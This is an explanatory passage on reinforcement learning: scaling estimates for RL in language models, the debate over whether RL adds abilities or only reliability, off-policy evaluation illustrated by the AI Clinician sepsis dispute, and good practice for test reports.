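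The training line is about half as steep as the inference line on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That figure is rounded up, since the percentages he reads from the o1 chart imply a factor of about 4,000, and those from a later chart, which rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, imply about 7,000.

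OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing-power axes of the original o1 charts. The November 2025 revision of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* includes a later copy with relative numbers, which confirms that both charts cover a hundredfold range of computing power.

The rule also predicts that a model with ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor will match its accuracy with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's charts show roughly this for o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount on two benchmarks, but that supports the rule only if GPT-5 also had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which Ord infers from the pattern itself.

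A shallow slope mattered little while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. The table shows what happens as that share grows, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Total with ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
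| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. In the third row, the two stages use the same amount of computing power. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close.

He also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The estimate combines three rough figures: each new generation of GPT used about 100 times more pre-training, earlier studies suggest that matching the resulting improvement takes about 1,000 times more inference, and his own rule doubles the number of tenfold increases for reinforcement learning from three to six. One of those earlier studies was Jones's work on the board game Hex, so the estimate is much less secure than the comparison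 of the two o1 charts.

Even an expensive increase in training can be worth paying for, because a developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Suppose pre-training and reinforcement learning each cost $1 billion, and serving users costs $10 billion. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold would add $9 billion. Getting the same gain by tripling the tokens used in inference would add $20 billion, so the extra training is cheaper. The next tenfold increase in training would add $90 billion, while tripling the tokens would still add $20 billion. This fits Ord's revised forecast, which allows for another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning before cheap scaling ends.

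### Does low information flatten the curve?

Ord suggested that the shallow slope fits the low information content of each attempt. A critic replied in an online discussion that a constant inefficiency can't change the slope. If performance rises as a log₁₀ C, where C is computing power, and reinforcement learning wastes all but one part in k, performance becomes

a log₁₀(C/k) = a log₁₀ C − a log₁₀ k

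With k = 10,000, the curve moves four powers of ten to the right but stays just as steep. It flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit and proposed a way the inefficiency could grow. DeepSeek's answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps, so later steps needed more computing power. When answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total computing power rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much computing power allows only 10 times as many steps. If ability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of computing power is half what it would be with answers of constant length. Ord said this calculation relied on some large assumptions and might explain only part of the effect.

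The critic accepted the calculation and agreed that the slope is probably shallower for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in computing power as pre-training, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. A gain that takes 100 times more computing power in pre-training would therefore take 1,000 to 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning on the critic's estimate, and a million times more on Ord's. The critic also expected the slope to steepen as developers spent more on new problems, because some of the flattening may come from training too long on the same ones.

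Another weakness of the information argument is that some bits are far more useful than others. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.6 billion parameters by reinforcement learning while adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every parameter raised it to 55.2%, so adjusting the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of that gain.

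Imitating worked solutions was less effective at this size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with imitation. (The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another, so the gain from each method is unclear.) Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain many irrelevant details, which the model can't tell apart from the relevant ones. In their account, a reward is linked only to the features that affect success, and the effects of the others cancel out over many attempts.

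A few well-chosen bits of information can therefore greatly improve a model's performance when it already has most of the knowledge a task requires. This makes the information argument less reliable for predicting scores on the tasks a model was trained on. It doesn't resolve Ord's concern about breadth, because all six tests were in mathematics.

### Forecasting a long training run

Ord had to rely on a few curves from company charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran their own experiments, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) They fitted the model's pass rate R to the formula

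R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ]

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that training approaches, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 2 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 40% after 5,000 hours, 52% after 10,000, 58% after 20,000 and 59% after 40,000. The straight-line law for Craftax has no such ceiling.

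Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. They left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because including them made the results less stable.

In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the results up to 100,000. The actual pass rate followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These are good results, though the effect of doubling or tripling computing power is easier to predict than the effect of the tenfold increase in the Craftax test.

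The ceiling depended on details of the method. One program generates the answers and another updates the model, and small rounding differences between them change the probabilities used in the update. Computing the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final method, ScaleRL, suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But when Khatri and colleagues removed the extra precision from ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model's results changed little, although the extra precision helped more with a larger model.

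A method that does better in a short run can also do worse in a long one. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. A team that chose its settings after a few thousand GPU-hours might therefore reject the ones that would eventually do best. Fitting A and B separately reduces this risk, provided the test runs last long enough to show where the curve bends.

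The ceiling applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of data. The larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning, and its ceiling was much higher. More computing power in these experiments meant repeating the same problems, so new problems might raise the ceiling. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise finds that the returns depend on how the starting model and the problem set interact. It recommends using more problems when there is time for only a few training steps, and more answers to each problem when there is time for many.

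The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose steadily, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well such forecasts apply to other kinds of task. The formula is most useful for deciding whether to continue a training run, and much less useful for predicting how a different model would perform.

Ord's straight lines are compatible with this curve. He assumed they were the middle part of an S-shaped curve, and that part looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. Near the ceiling, ten times more reinforcement learning would improve performance even less than his rule suggests, unless the developer also changed the model, data or method.

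### Dividing computing power between pre-training and reinforcement learning

A formula for one fixed model can't show whether a developer should have used more compute for pre-training first. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that choice with chess, where experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. They pre-trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move of the solution.

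From 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they derived the law

R = f(L) + g(N, T) [log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref]

Here R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the model's prediction error after pre-training, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference level of 10²⁰ operations. f gives the performance at that reference level, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

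Suppose one model has f = 0.40 and g = 0.08, and another, with more pre-training, has f = 0.50 and g = 0.10. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, the first model goes from solving 32% of the puzzles to solving 40%, while the second starts ahead and improves faster, from 40% to 50%.

The experiments showed both effects. Models with lower prediction error after pre-training did better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the reference level. The slope also rose with the number of pre-training tokens. In these experiments, then, the slope depended on the starting model, whereas Ord's rule treats it as a property of reinforcement learning.

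Shen and colleagues used the law to estimate how best to split a fixed amount of computing power. The estimated best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting reinforcement learning too early gave poor results because the extra training didn't make up for a weak starting model.

These shares shouldn't be applied directly to the largest models, because the estimates stop at 10²¹ operations in total, about 10,000 times less than Ord's figure for pre-training leading models. The straight-line form also covers only the part of training before performance levels off. To check the results outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and tested versions with 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pre-training. Versions with more pre-training again did better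 and improved faster, but Shen and colleagues couldn't check the effect of model size because they used only one size.

More reinforcement learning helped much less when the chess models had 16 attempts at each puzzle. For the larger models, the share of puzzles they solved at least once stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly, while more pre-training often raised it.

### New abilities or greater reliability

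The result with 16 attempts is relevant to a dispute over whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If training only improves reliability, the gains must end once the model reliably solves everything it could already solve some of the time.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model's average chance of solving a problem is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

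In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In several families of models, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes good answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that it can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They found that training on a stronger model's answers could widen that range instead.

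Lucky guesses could explain part of the original models' advantage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the original models' advantage in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

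Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that the measure is at fault. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and they used another language model to judge the reasoning. On this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

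They also prove that the training favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If those rates are 90% and 20%, and 30% of attempts use correct reasoning, the average reward is 0.41 and its standard deviation is 0.49. Correct reasoning then gets an average weight of about +1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.4, so correct reasoning becomes more common.

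The proof explains how a model's reasoning can improve, but it only describes a shift in probability toward reasoning the model already produces, so it does not establish whether the improved reasoning is new. The experiment is stronger evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It depends on a fallible judge, although Wen and colleagues confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks.

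Later studies haven't settled the matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model with 14 billion parameters raised its success rate on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Shen and colleagues found that, on the easy chess puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On the hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

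Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose success on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find where the gain came from, they let the original model write the answers but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens raised success to 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain by itself.

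Raising the probability of the original model's most likely answers produced no consistent gain on AIME, so in this case training did more than strengthen existing tendencies. It changed a few decisions, and the original model could produce most of the solution once those decisions were made for it. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Because the mixture has to run both models at every step, Zhang and colleagues use it as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it as a way to save computing power.

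The distinction between ability and reliability becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a chess puzzle needs three correct moves and the model finds each with a probability of 4%. It would solve the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts, so it would appear unable to solve it in almost any practical test. If training raises each probability to 50%, the model solves the puzzle one time in eight, even though it could already find each move before the training.

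A model that never succeeds learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards, so it needs another way to solve a hard problem for the first time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can make this possible and extend what a model can solve. Khatri and colleagues also describe an earlier project, ProRL, which reported new solution strategies after 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a mix of reasoning tasks. The evidence therefore supports a limit on the standard method with a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general can't add abilities.

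The number of attempts matters more to a buyer than the model's label. A buyer who needs one dependable answer should compare models on their first attempt, where reinforcement learning usually helps. Success within 256 attempts is useful only to a buyer who can pay for them and reliably recognise the correct answer.

### Ord's forecast after a year

Ord predicted one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which reinforcement learning would no longer yield gains for little compute. Large gains have continued. Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show the best score on its index of general capability rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the period since September 2024. The best score on the hardest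 level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

These gains are consistent with the first part of Ord's forecast. They rule out an immediate slowdown, but he hadn't predicted one. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

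Benchmark scores can't test the second part, which is about cost. Developers don't publish how they divide computing power between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and they usually keep their training curves confidential. The recent gains may have come from more reinforcement learning, more pre-training, better data, better methods or longer answers, and they may have been expensive. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before, although that money pays for much more than training.

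A developer could test Ord's claim by training copies of one pre-trained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then comparing their accuracy at the same answer length. If accuracy rose much faster than his rule predicts, the expensive part of the table above would matter less. Without such results, a customer can't tell how much of a new model's improvement came from reinforcement learning, or what the next improvement will cost.

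## Testing a policy before it makes real decisions

Developers can freely test a language model on mathematics problems because a wrong answer does no harm, but a hospital can't test an unproven treatment policy on patients that way. It can instead estimate the policy's results from records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it is limited by the same gaps in the records as offline learning.

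### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling, the standard method, gives more weight to past runs that resemble what the new policy would have done. With N recorded runs, the estimated value of the new policy is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙ Gₙ

where Gₙ is the return of run n. The weight wₙ is a product over all the steps of that run:

wₙ = ∏ [ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Each factor divides the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old one would.

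Suppose the old building controller bought cooling at random on 10% of mornings, and a new controller would buy it every morning. A day with a purchase gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and a day without one gets 0. If 10 of 100 recorded days include a purchase, and each of those 10 has a return of −12.5, the estimate is (10 × 10 × −12.5)/100 = −12.5, which is the correct value.

The method becomes unreliable when a run contains many decisions. Suppose past operators chose the new policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps. Only one record in 2²⁰, or about a million, matches the new policy throughout, and it carries a weight of about a million. A set of 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of containing a match. The estimate is zero if there is no match and about 10,500 if there is one match with a return of 100, even if no real return can exceed 100. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that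 its errors would average out over a huge number of such datasets, but that doesn't help a hospital that has only one.

The weights also depend on the old policy's probabilities. When the old policy was a group of doctors, nobody recorded these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the quality of the result depends critically on this estimate. If the true probability is 0.50 at each of 20 steps and the estimate is 0.45, the final weight is about eight times too large.

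### What the remedies assume

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. If 12 of the 100 recorded mornings included a purchase, the plain estimate for the new controller would be −15, while the weighted one would still be −12.5. The weighted estimate always falls within the range of recorded returns, but it has some bias, which disappears only as the number of matching records grows. With a single match, the estimate is that record's return.

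Another variant weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run, but not when the only reward comes at the end, for survival.

Researchers can avoid the need for matches by fitting a model of how patients respond to treatment, then running the new policy in the model or calculating the policy's value directly. These estimates vary much less from one dataset to another, but they are right only if the model is accurate for the decisions the new policy would make, including those that are rare in the records.

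Doubly robust estimates use the records to correct a model. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the records of

Q̂(s, π(s)) + w [ r − Q̂(s, a) ]

where Q̂ is the model's prediction, π(s) is the new policy's action, and a and r are the recorded action and reward. If the model puts the return from a morning purchase at −15, each recorded purchase shows an error of 2.5. With purchases on 10% of days and a weight of 10, the average correction is 2.5, which brings the estimate to −12.5. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Jiang and Li, extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It aims to combine the low variance of models with the lack of bias of importance sampling. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) develops a version for tasks without a fixed end, and explains the name: the bias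 shrinks if either the weights or the value estimates are accurate. When almost no records match, however, there is little to correct the model with.

All these methods fail if an unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For example, half the patients might look much sicker at the bedside in a way the records don't capture, and doctors might choose treatments based on what they see.

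| Patients | Share given the drug | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Sicker | 80% | 50% | 60% |

The drug helps both groups, and giving it to everyone would raise survival from 70% to 77.5%. But most of the patients who received it were from the sicker group, so survival in the records was 67% with the drug and 82% without it. Importance sampling gives every treated patient a weight of 2 and estimates 67% survival for a policy of always treating. A model fitted to the records predicts the same 67%, and the doubly robust correction is zero because the model fits the records perfectly. Adding a million more records would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

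### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. It is uncertain how best to balance the two and when best to start vasopressors.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to find a better policy for treating sepsis. They developed it with records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering program used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient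 to one of 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor. The agent received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

Komorowski and colleagues used the Boston records to count how often each action led from one state to another. They left out transitions with fewer than five examples and calculated the best policy for the resulting Markov decision process. They did this 500 times with different clusterings, scored each policy by weighted importance sampling, and kept the policy whose score had the highest lower confidence bound.

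In the other hospitals' data, the chosen policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The AI Clinician's claimed value of 84.5 looks too good when converted into deaths. With γ = 0.99 and about 14 steps per patient, the average in the Boston data, a policy that saved everyone would score about 87. On that scale, the doctors' score of 56.9 implies a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, while 84.5 implies less than 2%. Changing two treatments is unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths. More likely, the estimate gives most of its weight to patients who were less sick or had short stays.

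The comparison was also sensitive to the estimated probabilities of the doctors' actions. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated those probabilities in 500 ways, the policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of them.

### The dispute over its score

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors did. They attributed this to importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagree. If an agent departs from the doctors' treatment in difficult cases, deaths in those cases therefore lower the doctors' score but barely affect the agent's.

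They also criticised the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the record may show a normal average pressure alongside the drug. An agent could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one of these patients, the agent recommended no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the usual target.

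The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They stressed that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They objected that Jeter's group had used a different model and a much narrower set of patients, and had drawn conclusions from a single case. They explained that the strange result arose because a policy of no treatment matches only patients who received none, and those patients are the healthiest.

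The objection about the re-creation is sound, and the single untreated patient is weak evidence about the original system. The defence of the score is less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues argue that if the estimate favoured healthy, untreated patients, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. But the AI Clinician learned its actions from the transition counts. Importance sampling was used only to score the finished policies and choose among them, so a biased score would not necessarily lead the system to recommend withholding treatment.

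Their other checks are useful but limited. Simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality. This shows that the model reproduces the average result of the treatment it was fitted to, but not that it can predict the results of a different treatment. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so in those states the policy was not recommending something untried. But an action that doctors chose 5% of the time still multiplies a record's weight by about 20, and three such actions in a row multiply it by about 8,000.

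In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had already measured how few patients such estimates rely on. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The study used the same Boston database and the same number of states and actions, and tested each learned policy on 3,855 patients.

| Policy | Test patients with any weight | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
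|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 3,855 | 13 |
| Always the doctors' most common action | 167 | 6 |
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

An estimate of the learned policy's effect on mortality was based on 25 patients with unusually short stays. Even a policy designed to stay as close as possible to normal practice matched the treatment of fewer than 5% of patients.

The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided weights of zero by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but not with equal weight. Suppose doctors choose the recommended action half the time and a particular alternative 20% of the time. If the 1% is divided equally among the 24 other actions, a step where the doctor chose that alternative multiplies the record's weight by about 0.002, while a step where the doctor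 chose the recommended action multiplies it by about 2. One disagreement therefore makes a record count nearly a thousand times less than it would if the doctor had followed the recommendation at that step.

None of the remedies gave Gottesman and colleagues a reliable answer. Plain importance sampling produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The learned model valued the policy at about 70, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and stays of average length, even zero mortality would score only about 50. A weighted doubly robust estimate rated the learned policy above the doctors', but it carried over the model's overestimate. With a weighted estimate that used no model, the apparent advantage disappeared and the policy of never treating anyone scored best.

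Gottesman and colleagues also tested the AI Clinician paper's further argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's advice. A plot of mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero. They found similar curves for a random policy and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so large differences are associated with high mortality even when the advice is useless.

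The agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which was plainly suspect advice. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though there were hardly any records of it. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) describes the same criticism of Q-learning for sepsis.

### Evidence since the AI Clinician

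Later work has addressed some of these objections. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. Their agent made one yes-or-no choice an hour. Its reward included changes in blood pressure and organ function as well as death in hospital. They trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

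The agent would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, compared with 31% under their doctors. Its estimated reward, using weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The odds of death were also lower when treatment agreed with the agent's rule (odds ratio 0.81). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that ratio corresponds to about 35% dying.

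Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients and planned several checks for unrecorded ones. In one, they tested whether following the rule appeared to affect something it could not plausibly change, such as whether death fell in an odd or even block of time. They also calculated how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the result. A rough calculation from the odds ratio suggests that a factor linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 could explain it. Bedside signs of severity could plausibly be that strong, so a trial is still needed, and the study is a good reason to run one.

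A randomised trial, ARISE FLUIDS, has since tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. The trial was designed for 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to its protocol, *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*. One group received less fluid and earlier vasopressors than the other. Peake and Macdonald (2026) published the results in June. The medical site St Emlyn's reports in *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* that both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the early-vasopressor group (0.6% compared with 5.0%). Survival at 90 days was similar, according to the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*.

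The trial doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to each patient and might still identify people who benefit. But it doesn't support the idea that giving all patients less fluid and earlier vasopressors would save many lives. It also shows the value of random assignment. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) notes that observational studies of vasopressor timing conflict, plausibly because the sickest patients receive vasopressors soonest.

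Researchers still rely on the older evaluation methods. *EHR-MPC* (2026) reports that both a new planning method and a Q-network beat doctors under weighted importance sampling, but warns that such estimates vary widely when the policies differ substantially. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* supports the concern about fixed time steps. In a simulated trial, policies trained on data with fixed time steps adapted poorly to irregular decision times, and the usual tests on old records could not detect this weakness if the records used the same steps. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to the AI Clinician's recommendations, so its effect on survival remains unknown.

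### What a high average can hide

Go programs can play any number of test games without harming anyone, yet ordinary testing missed a serious weakness in them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into blunders that ordinary opponents rarely provoked.

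The same opponents beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned the approach and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. KataGo versions trained to defend against the attack still had the underlying weakness, so practising against known failures didn't make the program safe from related ones.

An average win rate over ordinary games would hardly reveal such a weakness. Suppose a program wins 99% of normal games but only 3% against an opponent that exploits its weakness. If one test game in a thousand is against such an opponent, the overall win rate falls only from 99% to 98.9%. An Elo rating would also hide the weakness, because Elo assumes that players can be ranked consistently.

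More random tests help only with failures that occur at random. If a policy fails in one run out of 1,000, 100 test runs will show no failure 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even then, the policy may fail in a situation that the test conditions exclude, or when a person deliberately looks for its weakness. A tester should therefore search for failures as well as sample typical cases, for example by training a second agent to find conditions under which the policy does badly.

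### What a test report should contain

A test of one trained policy is weak evidence about the method that produced it. Reinforcement learning depends on random numbers, from a network's initial weights to the actions an agent tries, and a different random seed can lead to a very different policy. The chip-layout agents were unstable in this way, and Gottesman and colleagues also found large differences in treatment advice. They clustered the sepsis patients into 100 states, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starts. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time on average. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

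A report should therefore give the result of every training run, including failed ones. Suppose five runs score 91, 90, 89, 88 and 30. Their average is 77.6 and their median is 89, but a report of only the best run would give 91. A company that plans to retrain the system each year needs to know that one run in five failed. Five runs are often too few to compare two methods. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, each method needs about 32 runs for a 5-point difference between their averages to be twice its standard error. Testing one policy for thousands of episodes can't replace these runs, because it measures only how that policy's results vary.

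The report should also show results for the worst cases. Suppose that with a learned controller, cooling costs 12 on 95 days out of 100 and 60 on the other five, while with a simple rule it costs 15 every day. The learned controller has the lower average daily cost, 14.4 against 15, but its average over the worst 5% of days is four times the rule's. In medicine, the report should give separate results for the sickest patients, because a policy can do well on average but badly for them.

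Tests should include conditions that differ from those in training, such as another hospital, a broken sensor or decisions at irregular times. For the building, swapping the morning and afternoon prices would expose a policy that simply fills the store whatever the price. Testers should choose these conditions before seeing the results, and keep some out of development so that nobody can tune the policy to them.

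Every comparison needs a strong, simple baseline with the same information and a fair amount of tuning. For the building, that is the rule based on the two prices. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their agent with simple rules for starting vasopressin, such as starting it when the dose of the first drug reaches a threshold. A deliberately bad policy is also a useful comparison, because if random treatment or no treatment scores better than experienced doctors, the evaluation is probably flawed.

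When the evidence comes from old records, the report should state how many of them really contribute to the estimate. A common measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

If one record has a weight of 1,000 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the 100 records provide about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted ones. The report should describe the patients whose records have most of the weight, and clinicians should check that description for causes that the records leave out. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that no causes are missing, so a policy that passes every test on old records still needs a staged live trial.

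## Choosing a policy that people can read

A test report shows how well a policy performs, but not why it chose a particular action. A team can try to explain a neural network after training, or it can use a policy simple enough for people to read. How simple the policy has to be depends on who will read it.

### Who needs to understand a decision

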